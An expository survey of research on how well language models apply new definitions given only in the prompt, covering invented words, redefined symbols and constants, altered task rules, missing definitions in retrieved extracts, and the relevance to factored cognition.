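# How well language models use new definitions supplied only in the prompt

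## What using a definition from the prompt involves

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, which depends on the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are billions of numbers, fixed by training, that store lasting information such as the rules of English grammar, the capital of Egypt, and the definition of a prime number. The prompt is the text that a person or another program gives the model when using it. The model can use information in the prompt while producing its continuation, but the prompt doesn't change the weights, so a later conversation starts without that information.

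There are two ways to give a model a new word, operation or formal system. A developer can fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights by training it further on text about the new concept. Or a user can write the definition into the prompt. When material in the prompt changes what a model does without changing its weights, researchers call this in-context learning.

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper in which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They contrasted fine-tuning, which typically took thousands of labelled examples or more, with prompts that held a few dozen examples, one example, or only an instruction. They deliberately chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or just recognises one from training. This is hard to find out for most tasks, but easier with a truly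 new definition, because the model has nothing to recognise. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) use this case to defend the word "learning" in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They think most readers will agree that a model has learned something if it meets a new definition and then uses it to answer questions correctly.

### Definitions and examples

Most research on in-context learning has dealt with examples, which pose a different problem from definitions because the model has to infer the rule. Suppose a prompt introduces an operation ⊛ by showing that 2 ⊛ 5 = 5 and 2 ⊛ 9 = 9. These examples fit the sensible guess that ⊛ picks the larger number, but they fit the rule a ⊛ b = ab − a − b + 2 just as well. The first rule gives 3 ⊛ 4 = 4, while the second gives 7. A definition would settle every case in advance, and the model would have to apply it correctly. *CL-bench* (Dou,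 Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,899 tasks that depend on new material in the prompt, separates the two problems. Three of its categories require deduction from stated knowledge, rules or procedures, and the hardest requires finding patterns in data or a simulated environment.

There is some evidence that models also process examples and written instructions differently internally. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that mattered most when a model picked up a task from examples, and those that mattered most when it was given a written instruction. The two top-twenty lists had seven heads in common in the Llama models with 3 billion weights, and only four in those with 8 billion. Adding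 the internal signals from both kinds of prompt usually helped more than adding either one, although for some models doubling a single signal did about as well. The tasks were mostly familiar ones like naming capitals, so the results bear more on how a model identifies which task to do than on whether it can learn a new concept.

A prompt often contains both a definition and an example, and a model may rely on the wrong one. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built prompts that give each of four attributes a made-up ending, through entries such as "many pab = pab-nak", and then show three of the four possible combinations, such as "big one zud = zud-or-um". The model has to supply the form for "big many wug". Combining the stated endings gives wug-or-nak, while copying the closest example gives wug-or-um. Of 17 openly released models, six put at least 70% of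 the two answers' combined probability on the copied form, eight put at most 30% there, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since a Pythia model with 12 billion weights copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion did not. Textbooks usually follow a definition with an example, and in most such cases copying the example gives the same answer as applying the definition, so a correct answer doesn't show which the model did.

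### The operation ⊛ and the star-primes

Take the definition again:

a ⊛ b = ab − a − b + 2

Direct application is substitution. For 3 ⊛ 4 it gives 12 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 7.

Some facts about ⊛ follow from the definition without appearing in it. Since a ⊛ 2 = 2a − a − 2 + 2 = a, the number 2 is the identity: it plays the part that 1 plays in ordinary multiplication. Regrouping the terms shows why:

a ⊛ b = (ab − a − b + 1) + 1 = (a − 1)(b − 1) + 1

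In words: subtract 1 from each number, multiply, and add 1 back. The operation is ordinary multiplication shifted up by one.

Now a second definition, built on the first. A whole number n of at least 3 is *star-prime* if it is not a ⊛ b for any whole numbers a and b that are both at least 3. (Without that lower bound every n would fail, because n = n ⊛ 2. The ordinary definition of a prime excludes n = n × 1 for the same reason.)

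A number n is star-prime exactly when n − 1 is an ordinary prime. By the regrouped rule, n = a ⊛ b means that n − 1 = (a − 1)(b − 1). If a and b are both at least 3, then a − 1 and b − 1 are both at least 2, so n − 1 is composite. Conversely, if n − 1 = cd with c and d both at least 2, then n = (c + 1) ⊛ (d + 1), where c + 1 and d + 1 are both at least 3. So n is not star-prime exactly when n − 1 is composite. Since n − 1 is at least 2, it is prime whenever it is not composite.

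So 8 is star-prime because 8 − 1 = 7 is prime, but 7 is not star-prime because 7 − 1 = 6 = 2 × 3, which gives 7 = 3 ⊛ 4. The first star-primes are 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 14. No number n above 3 is both prime and star-prime, because either n or n − 1 is an even number greater than 2 and therefore not prime.

Questions about this small system call on five abilities, which a model may have in quite different degrees:

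1. **Applying a definition.** Computing 3 ⊛ 4 is the plainest case. A model can also establish that 8 is star-prime this way, by trying pairs: 3 ⊛ 3 = 5, 3 ⊛ 4 = 7, 3 ⊛ 5 = 9, 4 ⊛ 4 = 10, and larger numbers only give larger results.
2. **Overriding a usual meaning.** Suppose a document drops the prefix and calls these numbers simply "prime". Within that document 8 is prime and 7 is not, and the model has to hold on to this against everything in its weights about the word.
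3. **Deriving consequences.** Is 1,000,004 star-prime? Trying pairs would take a long while. With the theorem the question becomes whether 1,000,003 is an ordinary prime, and it is.
4. **Stacking definitions.** Star-prime rests on ⊛, and more can rest on star-prime. Call two star-primes that differ by 2 "star-twins", such as 12 and 14. A slip about ⊛ now spoils answers two levels up.
5. **Noticing that a definition is missing.** A prompt defines ⊛, says nothing about star-primes, and asks whether 8 is one. The right response is to point out the gap. A model that fills it from the sound of the word will probably think of ordinary primes and answer no.

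These overlap, and one can sometimes replace another. Once a model has derived that a star-prime is a prime plus one, it can recognise star-primes without ⊛, so the stack of definitions is one level shorter.

### Factored cognition and calls that start fresh

Missing definitions are a particular hazard in factored cognition, which splits a hard problem into many small and mostly independent tasks. In the thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, by Ought (a non-profit that worked on the idea for AI alignment), a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate to up to 100 fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and can delegate to copies of its own, and so on. The approach is attractive for alignment because the reasoning happens in small, explicit steps that people can inspect and a machine can learn to imitate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying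 weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turns the idea into a training method called iterated amplification, which combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for problems too complicated for a human to judge directly.

Paul Christiano described the idealised form, HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in 2016. A human, Hugh, has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts with workers who can pass sub-questions to further workers, up to some total number of calls, and gets HCH by removing the limit. A real system has a limit, and with language models in place of people it is a tree of model calls.

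In Ought's version, each workspace is isolated except for the incoming question and the answers to its own sub-questions. Commercial agent software now works in much the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, a subagent that Claude starts normally has a fresh context, the prompt string is the only user-side content it receives from its parent, and it can start subagents of its own. One exception is a fork, which copies the parent's whole conversation and so is not isolated.

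A fresh call can use a concept only if it is in the weights or in the text the call receives. If every call runs on the same weights, and those weights were final before the task began, an idea that another branch of the tree produced during the task has to be sent in a message. Ought shortens long messages with pointers, which are references the recipient can open to see more, and file paths do the same job for software agents. But whatever the recipient opens still arrives as text in its prompt, and it still has to understand the definition from that text. A parent call with a question about 1,000,004 can send both definitions along with the question. If it has proved the theorem, it can instead send the question of whether 1,000,003 is prime, which the child can answer without a new concept, but not every concept can be replaced by a familiar one in this way.

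Ought's 2018 talk singled out a problem posed halfway through a mathematics textbook as especially hard for factored cognition. A newcomer with fifteen minutes lacks the concepts and heuristics that the usual reader has built up by solving many simpler problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He imagined agents that know only arithmetic, can get as far as algebra by the end of a day, and then stop existing. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He argued that no everyday metaphor conveys the method well enough for engineering use, so the agents would be executing steps that none of them understood. Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and that they should settle it by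 experiment on simple concrete tasks.

A language model is much better off than those agents because it already learned calculus in training. The objection still applies to concepts newer than its training, where its strength depends on how well the model can work with a concept it has only just read about, which can be measured.

### Ruling out prior knowledge

Measuring whether a model uses a definition takes some care. The GPT-3 paper included trials in which the model used a novel word in a sentence after seeing a single definition. *WinoDict* (2022) describes early work of this kind as purely qualitative and instead uses questions with a right answer. A right answer is still weak evidence that the model used the definition if it could have answered correctly without it.

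A model that ignored the definition of "star-prime" and answered as if it meant "prime" would be right for only three of the twelve numbers from 3 to 14. On random numbers near a million, it would be right about 85% of the time, because primes and star-primes are both rare in that range and "no" is usually the correct answer for either.

One safeguard is to invent the content. Dou and colleagues had experts write fictional material (such as a legal system for a made-up country), alter real material, or choose niche and very recent material. Fiction gives the cleanest test of the three, as long as it stays out of later training data. Altered material also tests whether the model can override its training, which favours the original. The model may already have seen niche material in training.

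Running the same tasks without the definition checks whether the model needs it. On CL-bench, a model without the context solved under 1% of tasks, and *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test built on everyday material, reports near-zero scores for the same check. The result is less clear in *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses 150 exercises from Terence Tao's version of his textbook *Analysis I* in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Tao builds many of the basic concepts from scratch in this version. The strongest specialised prover, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, proved 49.3% of the exercises within 128 attempts when its prompt included the local definitions, and 30.0% when it did not. A good part of its score therefore does not depend on reading the definitions, as might be expected when 35 of the 150 exercises need no local definition.

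The run without the definition cannot show why a model failed, though. Asking whether there are infinitely many star-twins is essentially asking for a proof or disproof of the twin prime conjecture, so a model may understand star-twins perfectly and still make no progress. Finding the cause requires a matched familiar version, which states the same problem in terms the model already knows. Taylor and colleagues restated all 150 exercises in the vocabulary of Mathlib, Lean's standard library, on which the provers had mostly trained, and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B's score rose from 49.3% to 72.7%. Human experts had to correct 33 of the machine-made translations, often for subtle faults. The match is also never exact, because the familiar version needs no definitions in the prompt and is therefore shorter, so some of the gap may come from length alone.

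## Invented words with dictionary-style definitions

The 2020 GPT-3 paper used only six invented words in its trials. The researchers defined all six and wrote an example sentence for the first, and GPT-3 wrote sentences for the other five. When told that a "Gigamuru" is a type of Japanese musical instrument, GPT-3 wrote a sentence in which the speaker has a Gigamuru, a gift from their uncle, and loves to play it at home.

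The researchers ran all six prompts in one sitting and omitted none, and GPT-3's sentences are all plausible. But there were no right answers to score them against, and a plausible sentence may use very little of the definition. The prompt defined a "Burringo" as a car with very fast acceleration, but GPT-3's sentence, in which the speaker's father drives one to work every day, would suit any car. Its sentence for "Gigamuru", defined as a Japanese musical instrument, describes a gift from an uncle that the speaker plays at home, which would also suit a board game.

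### Pronoun puzzles with a word replaced

*WinoDict* builds its questions from Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences where a single word decides what a pronoun refers to. If city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", then "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The researchers replaced the deciding word with an invented one and took its definition from the dictionary database WordNet. For example, "they feared violence" became "they plested violence", where to plest is "to be scared of, or want to avoid an object". They made the new words from letter sequences common in English and gave them suitable endings. The dataset has 496 puzzles, 180 from the original Winograd set and 316 from the larger, harder WinoGrande.

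The models did not have to write an answer. The researchers put each candidate noun in place of the pronoun and checked which version made the rest of the text more probable according to the model. They also tried the definition in two places, before the puzzle and after it. These are the scores on the Winograd puzzles for the best model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights, after five worked examples:

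| Deciding word | What the prompt adds | Added text before | Added text after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Definition | 85.5% | 93.8% |
| Invented | Synonym | 74.1% | 88.4% |
| Invented | Definition | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| Existing word with a new meaning | Definition | 66.1% | 75.6% |

With no added text, PaLM scored 95.6% on the original puzzles and 52.0% on those with invented words, where guessing gives 50%, so the invented-word puzzles require the definition. Ten volunteers, who needed no worked examples, got 91.7% of the invented-word puzzles right. On the WinoGrande half, PaLM scored at most 68.5% with a definition, while the volunteers scored 83.3%.

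The headline scores come from the last column, where the definition follows the sentence. This is an odd test of whether a model can apply a definition, because the model has already processed "plested violence" by the time the definition appears. It can solve the puzzle only because "to be scared of" is more likely to follow a sentence about councilmen who plest violence than one about demonstrators who do, which is closer to guessing a word's meaning from its use. The other column, where the definition comes first, is nearer to ordinary use. There, adding a definition lowers PaLM's score by ten points even when the word is familiar, and an unfamiliar word lowers it by about 13 more. Synonyms also have almost no advantage over definitions in that column, and on WinoGrande definitions do better.

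Giving an existing word the new meaning made the task harder in both positions, as expected if the old meaning interferes. On Winograd, accuracy was also 12% lower in relative terms for the longest quarter of the definitions.

### New terms in database queries

*MAGNIFICO* (Patel, Bhattamishra et al., 2023) tested new terms in a more practical task, translating English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A prompt might explain that "overpaid" refers to people with a salary of more than 30,000 and then ask about overpaid employees hired before a certain date. The model's query has to contain the right salary condition. The researchers ran each query and compared its output with that of a correct query.

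The researchers defined 24 meanings. For 18 of them, they tested three kinds of name: a plausible English word, a random string of letters, and an English word whose usual meaning conflicts with the new one. The prompt contained a one-line explanation of the term, five example questions with their SQL queries, or neither. Because some models were bad at SQL, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by its accuracy on the same questions in plain wording, and capped the result at 100%.

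Most of the 11 models did surprisingly well from the one-line description. For the larger models, the description worked about as well as five examples, but the smallest, LLaMA-7B, struggled without examples. Models trained to follow instructions beat their base versions, often by a lot. Scores fell when the name was a random string instead of a plausible word, and fell further when it was a misleading word. Part of the first drop may occur because plausible names hint at the meaning, as "runner-up" does for the second-largest value.

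Models did far worse when one question contained two new terms. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best, StarCoder was well behind, and the rest scored close to zero. This would matter for a tree of model calls, where a single message may need to include several definitions. However, models from 2023 are a poor guide to current ones.

The researchers also put the explanation near the start of a conversation of at least 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the term was a plausible word, GPT-3.5-Turbo's relative score fell from 91.5% to 84.9% and StarCoder's from 79.4% to 68.9%. When it was a random string, neither score fell by more than 0.2 points. Patel and colleagues suggest that a familiar word looks normal in a conversation, so the models may give little attention to its special meaning. Both models also did better when the explanation was nearer the end of the prompt.

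### Learning a word from its use

People pick up many words without seeing a definition. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, tried to train this ability directly with a method called Minnow. They took five sentences containing the same word, such as "ski", replaced the word with a placeholder, and trained a model to predict each sentence from the ones before it. They repeated this for thousands of words with the same placeholder, so the model could not store one meaning for it in its weights and had to work out the meaning from each prompt.

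A small model trained from scratch in this way, on 5.8 million tokens of speech addressed to children, matched a sentence to the right one of four new words 72% of the time. Llama-3 8B, which had trained on vastly more text, scored 71%. On a more varied collection of about the same size, the small model scored 77% and Llama-3 8B scored 78%. This much word learning therefore doesn't require internet-scale data. However, sentences that share a word often share a topic, so a model can find the right word by matching topics without learning what the word means.

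The researchers then trained Llama-3 8B with Minnow, and its score on the more varied collection rose from 78% to 87%. On a test without the topic shortcut, which asks whether a new word is, say, a noun or a verb, its score rose from 64% to 83%, where guessing gives 50%. The training changed only the vectors for two special tokens, the placeholder and a separator between sentences, so it probably made an existing ability easier to trigger. Some of the gain may also reflect a weak baseline. The untrained model saw the pseudoword "dax" instead of the placeholder, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge could have misled it.

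The best evidence on how current models handle real new words comes from *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026). *KoAGE* collected 4,271 recent Korean coinages, dated each one, and split each model's results at its training cutoff. Words from after the cutoff are nearly as good as invented ones for this test, because they are unlikely to be in the model's training data. The models had four tasks: define a word from the word alone, define it after reading one sentence that uses it, choose the word that fits a gap, and name how a word was formed (for example, as a blend or an abbreviation) when given its definition. The table also shows scores for the last task without the definition. Scores are averages over 13 proprietary models.

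| Task | Words from before the cutoff | Words from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Define, from the word alone | 34.7% | 11.1% |
| Define, after one usage | 51.7% | 31.2% |
| Choose the word for a gap, from four | 91.1% | 83.3% |
| Name how the word was formed | 53.9% | 48.5% |
| The same, with the definition | 57.2% | 59.3% |

One example of a word in use raises accuracy by 17 percentage points for older words and 20 for newer ones. On words from after its cutoff, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 19.5% to 41.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 25.8% to 51.8%. These figures probably understate what the models can do, because only exact definitions counted as correct, each request contained ten words, and the reasoning models ran at their lowest setting.

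Supplying the definition adds only 3.3 points for older words and 10.8 for newer ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that even a correct definition does little to change a model's existing analysis of a familiar word. But the two gains were measured on different words, which may explain some of the difference. More importantly, knowing what a word means may not reveal how it was formed, so a small gain is weak evidence about whether a model can use a word once it has the definition.

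How much a usage example helps depends on the form of the word. An example adds 13 points for the institutional terms in the collection, two-thirds of which are strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning. It adds 20 to 21 points for the other two groups. One of these is colloquial words, half of which are blends and abbreviations like *gapbunssa* (a sudden awkward silence), which keeps one syllable from each of three words. The form of an invented string like "plest" reveals even less about its meaning, almost nothing.

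Models are not especially good at interpreting word forms. On *KoNeoBench* (2026), the closest predecessor to *KoAGE*, every model scored below 50% on word-formation patterns. Models did better with whole phrases in a small English trial in *Dancing with Deer* (2025). The researchers invented ten expressions, such as "dance with the deer" for having a deep and meaningful conversation, and gave the meanings in the prompt. Models correctly interpreted new uses of all ten, though the researchers offer this as a rough guide.

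Kim and colleagues also had models coin words. When models received the parts of a real coinage, they combined them by the same method as Korean speakers in 82% of cases, but the proprietary models produced the exact word only about 37% of the time. In another experiment, four copies of a model talked over twelve episodes about something that a real community had named. When the copies simply conversed, they settled on a name in only 8–24% of sessions. When they also had personas, a social setting and a reminder of the ways to form Korean words, copies of three models settled on one in 88–94% of sessions. Abbreviations made up 32% of the groups' names, compared with 16% of the human ones.

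### When the definition paraphrases a known concept

The invented word "plest" just means "fear", so a model can solve the puzzle by finding the English word that fits the definition and then solving the original version. It has to read the definition to do this, but the concept is already in its weights.

To test whether models were using the definitions to look up words they already knew, *WinoDict* added twenty puzzles based on foreign words with no single-word English equivalent. One puzzle replaced the Spanish *estrenar*, to wear a piece of clothing for the first time, with an invented word. PaLM scored 76.0% on these puzzles, about the same as before, and the paper concluded that models were unlikely to be relying on a reverse dictionary lookup.

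This is weak evidence. Each of the twenty puzzles is worth five points, so even a fairly large difference could go unnoticed. *WinoDict* also gives an example in which the model must decide whether a speaker who can't wait to *estrenar* a new dress loves it or hates it. A model that took the word to mean "wear" would get that right. A better question is whether someone can *estrenar* the same dress twice, which a model can answer correctly only if it knows the word means to wear something for the first time.

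Some of the database questions pass this test. No dictionary sets the threshold for "overpaid" at 30,000. Patel and colleagues also added rows to the databases so that small errors in a query would visibly change the result. But other terms in their set just rename the minimum, maximum or average.

Invented words that paraphrase familiar ones also matter least for factored cognition, since a call can write "fear" instead of "plest". Tests of concepts with no familiar equivalent are small. One that Wang and colleagues used is Chimera, a set of 33 new words that each name a blend of two things, such as a cello and a bagpipe. GPT-4o judged which model wrote the better example sentence. Minnow training helped the base version of Llama-3 8B, which won 55% of the comparisons and lost 42%, but the instruction-tuned version got worse, winning 36% and losing 52%.

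### Made-up categories

Another way to rule out a familiar equivalent is to define invented words in terms of one another. In an example from *How to think step-by-step* (2024), wumpuses are shumpuses, shumpuses are impuses, impuses are happy, and Max is a wumpus. To determine whether Max is happy, the model has to follow this chain and ignore irrelevant statements, such as that jompuses are lorpuses.

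The format comes from PrOntoQA, a problem generator by Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. It builds a random chain of three to ten categories, attaches properties to them, picks a route along the chain as the proof, and writes the result in simple English. The grammar is so regular that a program can check each sentence of the model's written reasoning. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT were good at individual steps, even with invented categories. They failed mostly when several valid steps were available and they took one that led away from the answer, then did not return to the proof. This happened much less with true statements about real animals, so real-world knowledge had helped the models choose the route.

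Newer models have largely solved the original task. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) used a hard version with false statements about real categories, irrelevant sentences and proofs of one to three steps. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect on it by June 2025. The released problems stop at four or five steps, partly because the generator has only 17 category names, and *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) extends them to 64 steps with 624 names. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that even then the proofs need only one rule of inference: if all As are Bs and Max is an A, then Max is a B. A wumpus is defined only by its place in the chain and a property or two. High scores therefore show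 that models can keep track of new names and the stated relations between them, but not that they can work with a rich new concept.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) made the categories harder by adding exceptions. Its problems use pseudowords like "Kitylu" and "Atool", and reveal facts one at a time. Members of a category may inherit a property until a later fact blocks it for one branch, as when birds fly but penguins don't. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% and 96.6% on the easy versions of two kinds of category problem, and 70.5% and 80.3% on the hard versions. On chains of general rules with exceptions, it scored 64.3% and 55.1%. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, had a higher overall average than GPT-5.1.

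Nearly all of the nine models handled facts that supported their current conclusion better than facts that overturned it. Several correctly labelled a new fact as weakening the conclusion, then repeated the conclusion anyway. Sadhu and colleagues take this to mean that the models understood the fact but failed to revise their answer. If so, a prompt that amends a definition halfway through is riskier than one that states the final version once.

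## Familiar words given a new meaning, with and without the definition

A familiar word given a new definition still has its old meaning, which the model learned from a huge number of sentences, whereas an invented word like "plest" has only the meaning in its definition. PaLM scored lower on redefined words than on invented ones in *WinoDict*, which suggests that the old and new meanings compete.

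Psychologists study a similar conflict with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word like "red" printed in blue. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapts the task to language models. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest", while the usual meaning of "doctor" favours a competing answer, "hospital". A control prompt keeps the same two answers but defines a word not associated with "hospital". Any difference in results between the two prompts therefore comes from the usual meaning of "doctor", not from the difficulty of the answers.

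Models can make simple word substitutions based on a new definition. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a prompt stated, for example, that "letter" means "mouse", and the model then had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 word pairs, the probability of the redefined word (here "letter") rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. This is about the easiest use of a redefinition, since the model only has to swap one word for another.

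### Larger models once did worse

The best-known early test is Redefine, one of 11 winning tasks in a public contest run by McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023, *Inverse Scaling*). They offered prizes for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of Redefine's 1,244 items, the model is told to "Redefine π as 462" and must choose 4 or 3 as the first digit of π. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every item they sampled.

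In every series of models, the largest scored below the smallest. More than half of the series, including Google's PaLM, scored at or below chance at their largest size. McKenzie and colleagues think that larger models rely more on what they learned in training, and so less on the prompt. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes the same pattern in programming. A short Python program swaps the names of two built-in functions, one that prints text and one that measures its length, and large models prefer a continuation that ignores the swap.

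There were already reasons to doubt that the trend would last. Most of the models in the contest had not been trained to follow instructions. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that scores rose again in larger models on six of the 11 winning tasks, and that one worked example in the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all 11.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave the same 1,244 items to newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of them, and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%. When the redefinition was removed, both models used the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition was changing their answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also a recent model, followed the stated meaning on only 63.0% of the items, not far above the 50% that guessing would give on the original two-choice task.

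The 99.8% figure also warrants caution because newer models may have trained on the items, which have been public for years, and because each item requires only a simple step after the redefinition.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Redefining a symbol changes one fact, but changing the rules of a familiar task can affect every step, as *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) showed with 11 tasks. For example, addition in base 9 uses the same method that children learn at school, but 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89, because base 9 has no digit 9 and both columns carry.

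The researchers paired each task with a simpler question that checks whether the model has understood the change. For base 9, they asked which number comes next after a given one. These are some of the results for GPT-4 when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | What changed | Usual rules | Changed rules | Understanding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
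| Giving a Python program's output | Lists are numbered from 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging if a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows an inverted rule | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Judging if a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

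In the chess test, GPT-4 always gave the correct starting positions for the knights and bishops, but its accuracy in judging openings was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. So a model that can restate a new rule may still fail to apply it in a longer task.

Practice seems to matter more than closeness to the usual rule. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Sixteen worked examples raised its base-9 score to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed tasks may sometimes be inherently harder. For example, a musician asked for a melody in an unusual key may have to take the extra step of transposing it from the usual one. But such added difficulty can hardly explain a drop from 98.2% to 38.6% in two-digit addition.

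A later study, *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), automatically altered problems from mathematics and programming tests, for example by adding a final sentence that overrides an earlier number. All the GPT, Llama and Phi models tested were less accurate on the altered problems. However, *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini solved nearly all altered code problems when the prompt stated every relevant value, but fewer than half when they first had to infer a hidden one. For these reasoning models, applying a stated change was no longer the main difficulty, at least in short programs.

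### Redefined constants and units

In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) extended the π example to 15 constants and 16 units of measurement, and tested 19 models. Some redefinitions were mild (π is 4.5), some were far off (π is 500) and some were impossible (π is −10). Others swapped in another constant, so that π became the golden ratio or Planck's constant. The questions had three levels of difficulty, which for π were giving its first digit, multiplying it by 3 and using it to calculate the Earth's surface area.

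The researchers call an answer "anchored" if it was right before the redefinition and is wrong after it. On the hardest questions with the hardest swaps, asked as multiple choice, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights gave anchored answers to 3 of the 15 questions, the 70-billion model to 11 and the 405-billion model to 14. When the models wrote their own answers, they gave 3, 5 and 8 anchored answers. Listing the usual answer as an option seems to make models more likely to give it.

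Asking models to write out their reasoning did not reliably reduce anchoring, and the extended thinking mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced it only slightly. Worked examples helped most for about half of the models. Anchoring was less common for units than for constants.

These results look much worse than the 99.8% on Redefine, but part of the difference comes from the questions. The largest Llama gave no anchored answers when it had to multiply an impossible value of π by 3. The trouble came mostly with questions like the one about the Earth, which doesn't mention π. It also isn't clear that the expected answer to that question is right. Putting −10 for π in the formula for a sphere gives the Earth an area of about minus 1.6 billion square kilometres. A sensible reader might object that redefining a symbol cannot change the size of a planet, and give the real figure.

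The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of knowledge, because a model can anchor only on an answer it knows. Without any redefinition, the smallest Llama answered 8 of the 15 hardest questions correctly in its own words, while the 70-billion-parameter version answered 12 and the 405-billion-parameter version answered 11. This may explain why the smallest model anchored least. It doesn't explain the difference in anchoring between the two larger models, though that difference is only three questions with free-form answers. Stringli and colleagues also found that larger models gave more correct answers under the new definitions, even though they anchored more.

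Refusals further complicate the comparison. On average, more than half of the smallest Llama model's wrong free-form answers were refusals to accept the redefinition, compared with about 1% of the largest model's. Stringli and colleagues interpret the larger models' willingness to answer as false confidence, but it could equally be a greater willingness to go along with an odd request.

### When nobody supplies the definition

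In all of these tests the prompt contains the new meaning. Real documents often define a term once and use it many pages later, so a model that receives only the later passage has no definition to follow. Wu and Xiao give the example of a distribution agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names listed in Exhibit A. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the definition, the distributor does not have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list. GPT-5.6-terra got this wrong when it saw only the clause, but answered correctly once it had the definition.

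The definition is often missing when a system searches a document and passes only a few extracts to the model. When Wu and Xiao ran such searches on commercial contracts, the extracts included the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

To find out which words cause the most trouble, they made up the vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were invented words, and some were ordinary words used in the ordinary way. They chose the type of each term before a model wrote any questions about it. Each question had four options. The table gives the share of wrong answers without the definitions, on 456 questions split fairly evenly among the three types:

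| Model | Redefined words | Invented words | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 36.5% | 12.7% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.2% | 25.3% | 14.8% |

When the prompt gave no definition, GPT-6-astra was nearly three times as likely to make an error on a familiar word with a new meaning as on an invented word it had never seen. A word's rarity is therefore a poor predictor of error, because the invented words were the rarest.

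The error rate on invented words is low compared with the 75% expected from guessing among four options, so the questions must contain many clues to the meaning. These clues help with an invented word because nothing contradicts them, but they are less useful for a redefined word, whose familiar meaning already seems to fit.

Some of these errors are unavoidable, since a person who saw only the clause about reporting could not know what was in Exhibit A. But a lawyer would infer from the capital T in "Trademarks" that the contract probably defines the word somewhere, and could ask to see the definition. Wu and Xiao's models had to pick one of the four options and could not ask for the definition or look it up, so the error rates don't show how often a model would have noticed that the definition was missing if it had been free to say so.

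### Errors that repeat

A common way to catch mistakes is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. This works when errors vary between attempts. If a model tends to give the same wrong answer, more attempts will only make that answer look more certain.

Wu and Xiao tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 761 questions about their made-up vocabulary. With randomness turned off, the model answered 229 of the questions wrong. They then drew ten more answers to each question with randomness turned on. On 93 of the 229 (41%), all ten answers repeated the original mistake. Wu and Xiao call these errors stable. Such repetition requires a strong preference for the wrong answer, because a model has to choose it about 93% of the time to have even a 50% chance of repeating it ten times in a row.

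Majority voting did not correct 142 of the 229 errors. The uncorrected errors included 65% of those on redefined words, 58% of those on invented words and 43% of those on ordinary words, though the last figure is based on only 21 errors.

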